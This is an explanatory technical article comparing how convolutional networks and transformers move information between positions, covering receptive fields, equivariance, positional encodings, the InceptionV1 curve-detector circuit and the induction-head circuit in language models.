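# Token positions in transformers compared with spatial locations in convolutional networks

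## How convolution and attention move information between positions

Engineers use convolutional neural networks mostly for images, while transformers underlie nearly all large language models. Both turn an input into a set of vectors, one for each place in the input, and update those vectors through a stack of layers. In a convolutional network the places are spatial locations on a two-dimensional grid, and in a transformer they are positions in a line of tokens (words or pieces of words). The two designs differ most in how information moves between places, so a finding about the inside of one may not carry over to the other.

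A convolutional network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The first layer computes a new grid with a longer vector at each location, perhaps 64 numbers, and the next layer computes another grid from that one. Each number in the vector belongs to a channel, which holds the same kind of measurement at every location. For example, one channel's values might be large wherever the image contains a vertical edge. Some layers also make the grid coarser, so late in the network one location represents a large patch of the photograph.

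In a transformer, each token's starting vector, called its embedding, comes from a learned table. Every layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes a vector for every position and adds it to the vector already there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at one position the residual stream. It holds the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added, and every later layer reads from it. The small models in the study had 2,048 positions and typically 768 numbers at each. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

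### What stays in place and what mixes

The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers, which the first matrix expanded to 2,048 and the second brought back to 512. The paper describes this as two convolutions with kernel size 1. A kernel is the small grid of weights that a convolution applies at each location, with one weight matrix for each offset. A 1×1 kernel has a matrix only for the location itself, so it moves no information between pixels, and the MLP likewise moves none between tokens.

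A transformer with its attention removed could predict the next token only from the current one. Elhage and colleagues study the simplest such model, an embedding followed directly by the output matrix, and find that it can at best approximate the frequencies of adjacent pairs, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Any other information a language model uses from its context has to come through attention. In a convolutional network, information moves between positions through kernels wider than one pixel and through pooling, which takes the average or largest value of a small neighbourhood.

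Both networks use the same learned weights at every position, which is called weight sharing. In a convolutional network, the weight from one neuron to another depends on their channels and relative position, so shifting both neurons across the image by the same amount leaves the weight unchanged (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*). A transformer also shares its MLP and attention-head matrices across all token positions, but it does not have a learned weight for each relative position.

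### One notation for both

Andreoli (2019), in *Convolution, attention and structure embedding*, wrote the two mixing operations in a common form, and Elhage and colleagues later used much the same one. Let $x$ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors at the $n$ positions. Then, leaving out constant terms,

$$\text{convolution:}\quad y=\sum_{\Delta}(S_\Delta\otimes W_\Delta)\,x \qquad\qquad \text{attention:}\quad y=\sum_{h}(A^h(x)\otimes W^h_{OV})\,x$$

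The sign $\otimes$, a tensor product, joins two matrices that act on different sides of $x$. The left one works across positions and determines where information comes from. The right one works on the vector at each position and determines what that information becomes. For a single position $i$ the formulas say

$$y_i=\sum_\Delta W_\Delta\,x_{i+\Delta} \qquad\qquad y_i=\sum_h\sum_j A^h_{ij}\,W^h_{OV}\,x_j$$

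In the convolution, $\Delta$ is an offset. On an image, each offset has two coordinates, and a 3×3 kernel has nine offsets, from one step up and left to one step down and right. $S_\Delta$ is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects, for every position, the vector $\Delta$ away. Neither training nor the input changes it. $W_\Delta$ is the kernel's learned matrix for that offset.

In attention, $h$ numbers the attention heads, which run side by side and add up their results. $A^h(x)$ is the attention pattern of head $h$. Its row $i$ contains weights that sum to one and give how much position $i$ reads from each position $j$. $W^h_{OV}$ is the product of two learned matrices, one that compresses the source vector to the head's small working size and one that expands the result again. The pattern itself comes from two further matrices, which make a "query" from the reading position and a "key"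 from the position it might read:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(W^h_Q x_i)\cdot(W^h_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad A^h_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Here $d_h$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the softmax in the second step turns a row of scores into weights. These formulas depend on $i$ and $j$ only through the vectors at those positions.

By varying the left-hand matrices, Andreoli obtains a 1×1 convolution from the identity matrix alone, an ordinary convolution from a set of shifts, and attention from matrices computed from the content. Elhage and colleagues describe attention as "a convolution with dynamic, soft, possibly semantic positions". Their example is a head that attends to the previous verb, which may be two tokens back in one sentence and nine in the next. A head whose attention pattern was a shift would do exactly what one offset of a kernel does, and some heads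 in trained transformers come close.

However, attention differs from convolution in three ways. First, a kernel applies a different matrix to the left neighbour than to the right one, so its output can distinguish them. A head applies one matrix to everything it reads and adds up the results, so if it reads two tokens equally, it passes on their average. Vaswani and colleagues recognised this blurring as a drawback and gave each layer eight heads partly to counteract it. Second, in a model with 768 numbers per position and heads of size 64, $W^h_{OV}$ can carry at most 64 independent directions of the source vector, while a kernel matrix of the same size has no such limit. (Andreoli points out that one could impose the same limit on a convolution.) Third, a convolution is linear in its input, whereas attention is not, because $x$ also determines the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues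 run the model once to record the patterns and again with those patterns frozen, which makes their attention-only models linear in the tokens.

### Three positions by hand

Take three positions with a single number at each, $x=(1,0,2)$, so that every $W$ is a single number too. Give the convolution a weight of 3 for the left neighbour, 1 for the position itself and 2 for the right neighbour, and count anything beyond the ends as zero. Adding up the weighted shifts gives

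$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\3&1&2\\0&3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\7\\2\end{pmatrix}$$

The middle output is $3\cdot1+1\cdot0+2\cdot2=7$. Each diagonal of the matrix holds one repeated number, which is weight sharing in its simplest visible form.

The attention example uses one head with the score $s_{ij}=x_ix_j\ln 2$, so that exponentiating gives $2^{x_ix_j}$, and sets $W_{OV}=7$ to clear the fractions. The first position holds a 1, so its unnormalised weights are 2, 1 and 4, which sum to 7. The second holds a 0, so its three weights are equal. The third holds a 2, so its weights are 4, 1 and 16, which sum to 21.

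$$7\begin{pmatrix}2/7&1/7&4/7\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\4/21&1/21&16/21\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}10\\7\\12\end{pmatrix}$$

Swapping the first two inputs gives $x=(0,1,2)$. The convolution's matrix stays the same, and its output becomes $(2,5,5)$, which is not a rearrangement of the earlier output, $(1,7,2)$. The attention pattern must be recomputed, and the attention output becomes $(7,10,12)$, in which each input has the same result as before, at its new position.

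### Reach

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a plain stack of $L$ layers, where layer $l$ has kernel width $k_l$ and stride $s_l$ (the stride is the number of steps the kernel moves between one output and the next):

$$r=1+\sum_{l=1}^{L}(k_l-1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

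When every stride is 1, $n$ layers of 3×3 kernels have a receptive field $2n+1$ pixels wide, so ten layers cover 21 pixels. Practical networks reach further by using strides above 1, which multiply the width that every later layer adds. Araujo, Norris and Sim compute receptive fields of 195 pixels for AlexNet, an early image classifier, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet, and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which is usually enough to cover the whole image.

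The formula gives the pixels that can affect a unit, but fewer matter in practice. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures influence by the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. A central pixel can reach the output along many paths through the layers and a corner pixel along very few, so influence falls off roughly as a bell curve. For $n$ layers of $k \times k$ kernels with equal weights and no nonlinearity, the curve's standard deviation is $\sqrt{n(k^2-1)/12}$. Ten 3×3 layers give about 2.6 pixels, so most of the influence comes from within five pixels or so of the centre, although the window extends ten each way. The spread grows as $\sqrt{n}$, more slowly than the window, which grows linearly with $n$. Luo and colleagues confirmed that scaling on networks with random weights; training then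 widens the effective field.

One attention layer can read any position in the permitted context, however distant. A stack of width-3, stride-1 convolutions would need 2,047 layers to carry information from the first to the last of 2,048 tokens. Vaswani and colleagues gave these short paths as a main reason for using attention, since long paths make distant dependencies harder to learn. However, the computation in an attention layer grows with the square of the sequence length, while a convolution's grows linearly.

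An attention head may not read every token it can reach. Which tokens it reads and how far back they lie depend on the text, so an attention layer has no counterpart to the 21-pixel window that can be worked out before seeing an input.

### Symmetry

The swap in the worked example is an instance of equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the activations in a matching, predictable way. Formally, a function $f$ is equivariant to a set of transformations if for each transformation $T$ of the input there is a transformation $T'$ of the output with

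$$f(Tx)=T'f(x)\quad\text{for every }x$$

Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which $T'$ leaves the output unchanged. The two often occur together. For example, if a dog moves ten pixels to the right, the activations in a stride-1 convolutional layer shift by the same amount, and an average over all locations at the end of the network hardly changes.

Convolutions commute with translations, and any linear layer that commutes with translations is a convolution. *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) gives a short proof of the second claim for a row of positions that closes into a ring. Suppose a linear layer $M$ gives the same result whether one shifts before or after applying it, so $MT=TM$ for the one-step shift $T$. Comparing entries on the two sides gives $M_{m,n+1}=M_{m-1,n}$, so the weight between two positions depends only on the difference of their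 indices, which makes $M$ a convolution. Translation symmetry alone does not limit the size of the kernel. In Andreoli's account, symmetry restricts the layer to a weighted sum of shift matrices, and the designer then imposes locality as a separate constraint by discarding the large shifts.

The kernel extends past the available pixels at an image's borders, so convolution is exactly equivariant to shifts only away from the edges. Strides also weaken equivariance. In a layer with stride 2, shifting the input by two pixels shifts the output by one, but no output shift corresponds exactly to an input shift of one pixel. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) lists the equivariance of modern convolutional networks among common misconceptions. Convolution is not equivariant to rotation either, since rotating an image before convolving it generally gives a different result from rotating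 the output afterward.

Attention with no mask and no positional encoding has a much larger symmetry: it commutes with every permutation of the positions. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the rows of $x$. Queries and keys reorder along with them, so the table of scores has its rows and columns reordered, and the softmax works row by row and preserves this. Therefore $A(Px)=P\,A(x)\,P^\top$, and

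$$A(Px)\,Px=P\,A(x)\,P^\top P\,x=P\,A(x)\,x$$

The MLP acts on each position separately, so it also commutes with permutations, and reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs of every layer in the same way. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" therefore give the same three output vectors in a different order. Cirrincione (2026) concludes in *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* that a transformer without a positional signal cannot solve any task that depends on word order. The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other, so the conclusion should be limited to models that allow this, which most language models do not.

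BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words and reads in both directions, fits the condition. In *Convolutions and Self-Attention*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a small BERT with and without position information. Without it, the score on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 30.8 to 13.9. Scores on the other language tasks in the same benchmark changed by about four points or less, and the model without positions scored slightly higher on three of them. Much text classification apparently needs little more than the set of words.

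### Putting order back into attention

A model that generates text has to predict each token without access to it, so the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues implemented the mask by setting every forbidden score to $-\infty$ before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight zero. The mask also breaks the permutation symmetry, because it depends on positions in the sequence, whatever tokens occupy them. In the example above, masked attention turns $(1,0,2)$ into $(7,\,3\tfrac12,\,12)$ and the swapped input $(0,1,2)$ into $(0,\,4\tfrac23,\,12)$. The first two outputs no longer trade places when the inputs do. The last output is 12 both times because the final position attends to all three numbers and a single layer gives it no information about their order. A second layer would use the altered sums at the earlier positions, so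 its output at the final position would differ between the two inputs.

Most transformers also add an explicit position signal. With learned absolute encodings, the model has one trainable vector $p_i$ for each position index and adds it to the embedding of the token at that position, so the residual stream contains position information from the start. In Cirrincione's notation, where $M$ combines the query and key matrices and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the score contains the product $(e_i+p_i)\,M\,(e_j+p_j)^\top$. This product expands into a term for the two tokens, a term for the two positions and two cross terms. With the position term, a head can attend by position regardless of the text. Vaswani and colleagues compared learned vectors with fixed ones made of sines and cosines and got nearly identical results. They kept the fixed vectors, hoping they would extend to sequences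 longer than those in training.

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, leaves the embeddings alone and acts inside each head. It splits every query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, with a different speed for each pair. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, the dot product becomes

$$(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)=q_i\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k_j)$$

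so position enters the score only through the distance $j-i$. Moving two tokens along together leaves their score unchanged if their queries and keys are the same, which restores to the scores something like the translation symmetry of a kernel. Elhage and colleagues note that RoPE puts no positional information into the residual stream.

NoPE is attention with no positional encoding. Without a mask, it is insensitive to token order, which is the case Cirrincione's theorem describes. In a language model with NoPE, the causal mask is the only part of the architecture that distinguishes one position from another.

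Researchers study trained networks by looking for circuits, which are sets of features or components, with the weights joining them, that carry out an identifiable computation, such as detecting a curve or continuing a repeated phrase. Circuits in the two architectures can be compared by their span, their source of positional information and their symmetry. A convolutional circuit spans a patch of neighbouring locations whose size follows from the kernels, while an attention circuit can span a handful of tokens whose positions depend on the text. Kernels have offsets built in, whereas attention must get them from an encoding, the mask or the content. In either architecture, a circuit may have a symmetry that the architecture imposed or that training produced.

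## The curve-detector circuit in InceptionV1

Between 2018 and 2021 a small group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, traced circuits by hand through the early layers of InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier from 2014. The circuit they worked out in the most detail detects curves. Their articles call each channel a neuron, so a neuron here means one detector that the network applies at every location.

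The curve detectors are in the network's fifth layer, mixed3b. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes them as responding to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to one orientation. Possible orientations span the full 360 degrees, because an arc that bulges upward differs from one that bulges downward, and the ten detectors together cover most of them. A detector responds a little more strongly when the two sides of the curve differ in colour, or when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles. Otherwise colour, brightness and texture make little difference.

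### Reading the weights as a picture

The first layers contain filters for short edges. Later neurons combine these edges into lines and tiny curves. Mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b, has a simpler set of curve detectors. The curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from these simpler detectors and from line detectors.

In the notation used above for convolution, $W_\Delta$ is the kernel's matrix for the offset $\Delta$. Its entry in row $b$ and column $a$ is the weight from neuron $a$ in one layer to neuron $b$ in the next, when $a$ is $\Delta$ away from $b$. Choosing one pair of neurons and letting $\Delta$ run over a 5×5 kernel gives 25 numbers:

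$$K_{a\to b}(\Delta)=(W_\Delta)_{ba}$$

Each of the 25 weights belongs to a fixed offset, so they form a grid that one can print as a small image, with one colour for positive weights and another for negative.

When $a$ is an early curve detector and $b$ a full curve detector with the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve that $b$ detects, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. Activity in $a$ at an offset with a positive weight raises the activation of $b$, so $b$ adds up the evidence for short pieces of curve along the arc. *Zoom In* calls these pieces "tangent curves". Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better.

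These pictures simplify the network in one respect. The layer applies a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels, then a ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), then the 5×5 convolution. Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two convolutions together and ignore the ReLU between them. A picture is also useless until someone has used images to work out what the neurons at both ends of the connection detect.

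Which neurons are active varies from photograph to photograph, but the locations, relative to a curve detector, that can affect it and the weight each one has are fixed once training ends and are the same wherever the detector is applied. Along the widest path through mixed3b, InceptionV1's kernels are 7, 3, 1, 3, 3, 5 and 5 wide, counting two pooling steps, and three of those steps have a stride of 2. The receptive-field formula then gives a patch 91 pixels across, which covers about a quarter of a circle with a radius of 60 pixels. A curve detector therefore responds to an arc of such a circle, and the rest of the circle cannot affect it.

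### Testing the detectors

A neuron that responds to pictures of curves might be responding to something that tends to accompany them, such as clock faces. The researchers therefore drew curves themselves, varying the orientation and radius. The best drawings raised a detector's activation as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corners. One weakness of the detectors was that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations.

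In another test, the researchers took photographs that strongly activated one detector, rotated them, and recorded the whole family. As the first detector's activation fell, that of the detector for the next orientation rose. (Character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model, divide up their range in a similar way.)

The results are less clear for ordinary photographs. One of the ten neurons, which the researchers studied closely, is active in about 11% of cases, mostly at a low level. One researcher sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the activations. Strong activations nearly always went with a curve at the right orientation, while weak ones often went with images that had no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. Some of the remainder was labelling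 error, because many images labelled as unrelated turned out to contain faint curves. The evidence that the neuron detects curves is therefore much better for strong activations than for weak ones.

The most demanding test of the proposed algorithm was to build a replacement circuit from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, without training it or copying the trained values. The network had about 50,000 parameters over five layers. Its curve neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, but matched them less well on varied colours and textures. This shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that the trained network does nothing else. *Zoom In* reports that many smaller weights into the curve detectors remain unexplained.

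### Ten copies of one feature

Building the network by hand was feasible partly because the ten curve detectors are roughly rotated copies of one another, as are the weights that feed them, so the researchers did not have to understand each detector separately. Olah and colleagues, in their article on equivariance, treat the family as a single feature in ten versions. At any location, the ten activations form a list. Rotating the image around that location by one step should move every entry one place along the list, with the last returning to the start. This fits the definition of equivariance because rotating the input corresponds to reordering the neurons.

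The corresponding rule for the weights is

$$W_{a\to b}\approx W_{T(a)\to T(b)}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are neurons at particular locations, and $T$ maps each to its counterpart. For a rotation, $T$ moves the location around the centre and switches to the neuron for the rotated orientation. Rotating both neurons rotates the picture of the weights between them.

A short calculation shows why this rule passes the symmetry from layer to layer. Let $h_a(x)$ be the activation of $a$ on image $x$, and suppose the earlier layer is already equivariant, so that $h_{T(a)}(Tx)=h_a(x)$. If the rule holds exactly, the input to $T(b)$ on the rotated image is

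$$\sum_a W_{T(a)\to T(b)}\,h_{T(a)}(Tx)=\sum_a W_{a\to b}\,h_a(x)$$

which is the input that $b$ had on the original image. With equal biases, the activations match too. The argument needs every $a$ to have a counterpart, so a missing copy in one layer disturbs the symmetry of the next.

**From invariant to equivariant.** The rule is simplest when the input feature has no orientation, so $T(a)$ is the same kind of neuron as $a$. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives an example in mixed3a, where fifteen neurons respond to fine texture on one side and smooth, low-frequency patterns on the other. This contrast often occurs where a sharp foreground object meets a blurred background. The strongest weights into all fifteen neurons come from the same two clusters of neurons in the previous layer. The paper checks this by factorising the weights, which separates which input neurons matter from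 where they matter. This gave two combinations of input neurons, one responding to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both were mostly insensitive to the orientation of the test texture.

The detectors differ in how they arrange these two ingredients in space. With round numbers in place of the trained weights, a detector for fine texture on the left might apply these weights to the high-frequency ingredient:

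$$K_{\text{high}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{low}}=-K_{\text{high}}$$

Take a patch with fine texture in the left column and a smooth area in the right one, each giving an activation of 1 in its own ingredient. The texture contributes $1+2+1=4$, the smooth area contributes another 4, and the total is 8. Rotating both pictures a quarter turn gives the detector for fine texture at the top:

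$$K'_{\text{high}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the same patch, its positive and negative contributions cancel to 0. Rotating the patch by a quarter turn as well swaps the two totals.

The real circuit has exceptions. One input neuron contributes like the other high-frequency neurons, even though it already responds to a contrast between textures and its weights might be expected to form a stripe along the boundary. Still, similar families appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network, so they are unlikely to be an accident of InceptionV1's training.

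Other circuits combine equivariant neurons into an invariant one, which responds the same way at every orientation. For example, some neurons respond to green on one side and purple on the other, in various orientations, and the next layer combines them into a detector for a green spot surrounded by purple. From left to right, the colour changes from purple to green at the spot's left edge and back to purple at its right edge. The contrast neuron for "purple left, green right" therefore has positive weights on the left of its weight picture and negative weights on the right. The pictures for the other orientations are rotated versions of this one. If the image rotates, different contrast neurons supply the same total, so in the weight rule $T(b)$ is now the same kind of neuron as $b$. Olah and colleagues note that this is the high-low pattern with inputs and outputs exchanged. Curve detectors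 combine into circle detectors in much the same way, each contributing on its own side of the circle.

Early curve detectors feed into full curve detectors, and both kinds have an orientation. Olah and colleagues show the weights between four early and four full detectors, each set spaced at 90-degree intervals, as a four-by-four table of pictures. An early detector excites the full detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation, in both cases along the tangent of the curve. Each step down the table's diagonal rotates the picture by 90 degrees and otherwise changes it little. The weights therefore depend approximately on the difference between the two orientations, much as a kernel's weights depend on the difference between two positions.

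### Which symmetries the architecture imposes

When $T$ is a translation, it changes the locations of $a$ and $b$ but not their channels, so the weight rule becomes ordinary weight sharing. The architecture enforces this exactly, with or without training.

InceptionV1's architecture doesn't require neurons that detect rotated versions of the same feature to have related weights. Each of the ten curve detectors has its own weights, and training could have made them unrelated. The same is true of hue. Neurons that respond to one colour in the centre and the opposing colour around it come in versions for different hues, as late as the seventh or eighth layer. Each version excites the version for the same hue in the next layer and tends to inhibit those for slightly different hues. Hue and rotation can also interact. In a neuron that compares red on one side with its opposite colour on the other,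 swapping the hues has the same effect as rotating the neuron by 180 degrees.

In the middle layers, rotated copies of a feature become less common and mirrored copies become more common, presumably because photographs show many dogs facing left or right but few upside down. *Zoom In* traces two mirrored pathways for dog heads through three layers. The pathways inhibit each other, and then both excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The network could have reached a similar result more crudely by detecting eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

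A network can also learn translation equivariance instead of having it built in. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel, learns copies of the same edge filter at many positions when trained on images. Convolution makes this unnecessary by applying the same filter at every position. Olah and colleagues tried building in rotation as well. They trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be rotationally invariant. The untuned model classified images very badly, but it learned recognisable counterparts of the curve detectors and of several other families, including detectors for object boundaries and for parting fur. The researchers had found these families in InceptionV1 by inspection, so their reappearance is some evidence that they weren't just patterns the researchers hoped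 to see.

### Gaps in the family

The weight rule is only approximate, and Olah and colleagues give most of the reasons. Some families are missing a rotated or recoloured copy, and individual copies can be wired slightly differently. Some of the "transformations" are also not symmetries in the mathematical sense. Rotations form a group, so combining any two of them, or undoing one, gives another rotation. The article also counts short-snouted and long-snouted versions of a dog detector, and human and dog versions of the same feature, as a kind of equivariance, although no simple operation on an image turns one version into the other.

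Olah and colleagues picked the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing, and the hue neurons for their simple circuit. The full family of ten curve detectors cannot be quite as regular as the description suggests. The four in the example are spaced 90 degrees apart, but if all ten were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart and no two would differ by 90 degrees. A square kernel can also be rotated exactly only in quarter turns, so at other angles the weight pictures can match only roughly.

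Some of the holes may come from looking at single neurons. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a much larger learned set:

$$x\simeq b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a candidate feature, and $f_i(x)$ is its activation. A feature may be spread over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to several features. In mixed3b, Gorton found curve features that closely matched the known neurons and others that covered orientations no curve neuron covered. A neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into two single-curve features and a leftover double-curve feature, which shrank when Gorton made the autoencoder sparser. Gorton describes this as a very early report based on examples. The results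 make the curve family look more complete, but they measure responses to curves, so they don't show whether the weights between the new features follow the same rule.

### Measuring learned equivariance

Finding these families took people many hours of looking at neurons, which leaves room for selection. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, replaced the inspection with a score. For a channel $c$ and a rotation $g$, they compare the channel's map on the rotated image with the rotated map of every channel $c'$ on the original image, and keep the best correlation:

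$$\text{equivariance}(c,g)=\max_{c'}\ \text{corr}\big(f(gx)_c,\ g\,f(x)_{c'}\big)$$

A separate invariance score compares each channel only with itself. If the first score is high and the invariance score is low, the layer has rotated copies of the same feature detector in different channels, as the curve family does.

One study trained a seven-layer convolutional network on handwritten digits, leaving out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because they look too much like rotated versions of themselves or each other. In the early and middle layers, equivariance was much higher than invariance. The results there were nearly the same whether the training digits were upright, rotated randomly, or rotated with the network also having to predict the rotation. Early layers therefore seem to develop rotated copies of features even when the task doesn't reward them. The equivariance score generally declined with depth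 until the final pooling, which agrees with the hand-made catalogue for InceptionV1.

Bruintjes and colleagues also measured equivariance in six models trained on ImageNet, four convolutional and two of other designs, including a vision transformer, which applies attention to patches of an image. The convolutional models had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers, although neither architecture imposes it. But after the final pooling, the vision transformer had the most. Rotation equivariance in the intermediate layers had little correlation with accuracy, while translation equivariance had some. Because the six models were ready-made and differ in many ways, this comparison cannot establish that convolution itself caused the difference.

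The score handles only quarter turns, so it would identify the four curve detectors in the example better than a family spaced at 36-degree steps. It also keeps the best match among all channels, so a wide layer can score fairly well by chance.

Any method that matches channels one to one will also miss a symmetry spread across many of them. Equivariance is easiest to recognise when the transformation just reorders the neurons. Erdogan and Lucic (2025) looked for the more general case in *Group Equivariance Meets Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained two small autoencoders, one of them convolutional, on synthetic images of four shapes. They then fitted a single matrix $M$ to predict how the 256 activations in the middle layer change when the image turns by 90 degrees, and applied it repeatedly for larger turns, such as twice for a half turn. The predictions explained about 98.7% of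 the variance. Predicting no change explained about 5% for the convolutional model and 49% for the other.

They used the matrix to build an equivariant sparse autoencoder. An ordinary one tends to learn a separate feature for every orientation of the same thing, so its dictionary grows with the number of rotations. In theirs, an encoder $E$ gives all rotated versions of an image the same feature activations, a decoder $D$ reconstructs the activations $\psi(x)$ for the upright version, and $M$ restores the orientation. For an image rotated by $p$ quarter turns,

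$$M^p\,D\big(E(\psi(g^px))\big)\approx\psi(g^px)$$

The equivariant autoencoder had 2,048 features, while an ordinary autoencoder with room for all four orientations had 8,192. Erdogan and Lucic compared them on 180 yes-or-no questions about the images, such as whether a given shape was present in a given position. Classifiers that used a small part of the equivariant autoencoder's reconstruction generally did better, although an ordinary autoencoder with a more powerful encoder caught up when it could use more features at once. The equivariant version was worse at combining accurate reconstruction with sparse features. The experiments covered only synthetic images, small models and four rotations, so it is still unknown whether one matrix would describe rotation as well in a network like InceptionV1, where the symmetry is less consistent and weakens with depth.

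## The induction circuit in language models

Induction, one of the best-understood circuits in language models, connects different positions in each text, whereas the inputs to a curve detector always lie at the same offsets from it. The circuit continues a phrase that has occurred before. If a story mentions "Mr Dursley" and later reaches "Mr D", the circuit makes the rest of the name more likely. Elhage and colleagues found it in small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. A previous-token head in the first layer reads the token one step back. An induction head in the second layer finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

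### Continuing "Mr D"

Take the text "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr D". Language models often split an unusual surname into pieces, here "D", "urs" and "ley", so the text has eight tokens. The previous-token head adds a record of each token's predecessor to the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | smiled | . | Mr | D |
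| Predecessor, added in layer 1 | none | Mr | D | urs | ley | smiled | . | Mr |

In the second layer, the induction head at position 8 compares its own token, "D", with the predecessors in the bottom row. Only position 3 has "D" as its predecessor, so the head copies the token there, "urs", to position 8 as a prediction. If the model outputs "urs", the head makes the same comparison at position 9 and copies "ley" from position 4. After that it predicts "smiled", and if the story continues differently this time, other parts of the model have to outweigh the circuit.

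When the current token has not occurred before, an induction head mostly attends to the first token of the text and adds little. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* shows both behaviours in a small model run on the words "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley".

### The query-key and output-value circuits

A head's query and key matrices affect its attention scores only through their product, $W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$. Up to scaling, the score is $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$. $W_{QK}$ is called the head's query-key (QK) circuit, and it determines which positions the head attends to. The output-value (OV) circuit, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head outputs from those positions.

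Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $P$ the OV matrix of the previous-token head. If that head attends only to the preceding token, and the other first-layer heads are left out, the vector at position $j$ after the first layer is

$$x_j=e_j+P\,e_{j-1}$$

Substituting this into the second-layer score gives four terms:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j=e_i^\top W_{QK}\,e_j+e_i^\top (W_{QK}P)\,e_{j-1}+(Pe_{i-1})^\top W_{QK}\,e_j+(Pe_{i-1})^\top W_{QK}P\,e_{j-1}$$

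The second term produces induction. It compares the current token with the token before each candidate. If $W_{QK}P$ acts as a matching matrix, the term is large when the two tokens are identical. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the first head's output enters the second head through its keys. The OV circuit then only has to copy, so $W_UW_{OV}\,e_j$ should give a high score to token $j$ itself, where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts vectors into next-token scores.

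Both requirements can be checked in the weights. A matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In the two-layer model, the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying matrix. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it should copy. A harder test used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, which has none of the regularities of language. The heads still attended to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token.

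Elhage and colleagues later corrected one diagram that a software bug had made too simple. The link to the previous-token head was still as important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so the minimal circuit is incomplete even in a two-layer model.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for the same behaviour in 34 transformers of different sizes. They defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random sequences, because the weights of large models are much harder to analyse. In models with more than one layer, these heads formed early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small attention-only models, removing heads showed that induction caused most of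 this ability. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

### Why one layer is not enough

In the first attention layer, a key depends only on the token at its own position and on the position's index. The key at "urs" therefore does not depend on the "D" before it, so the matching term above does not exist.

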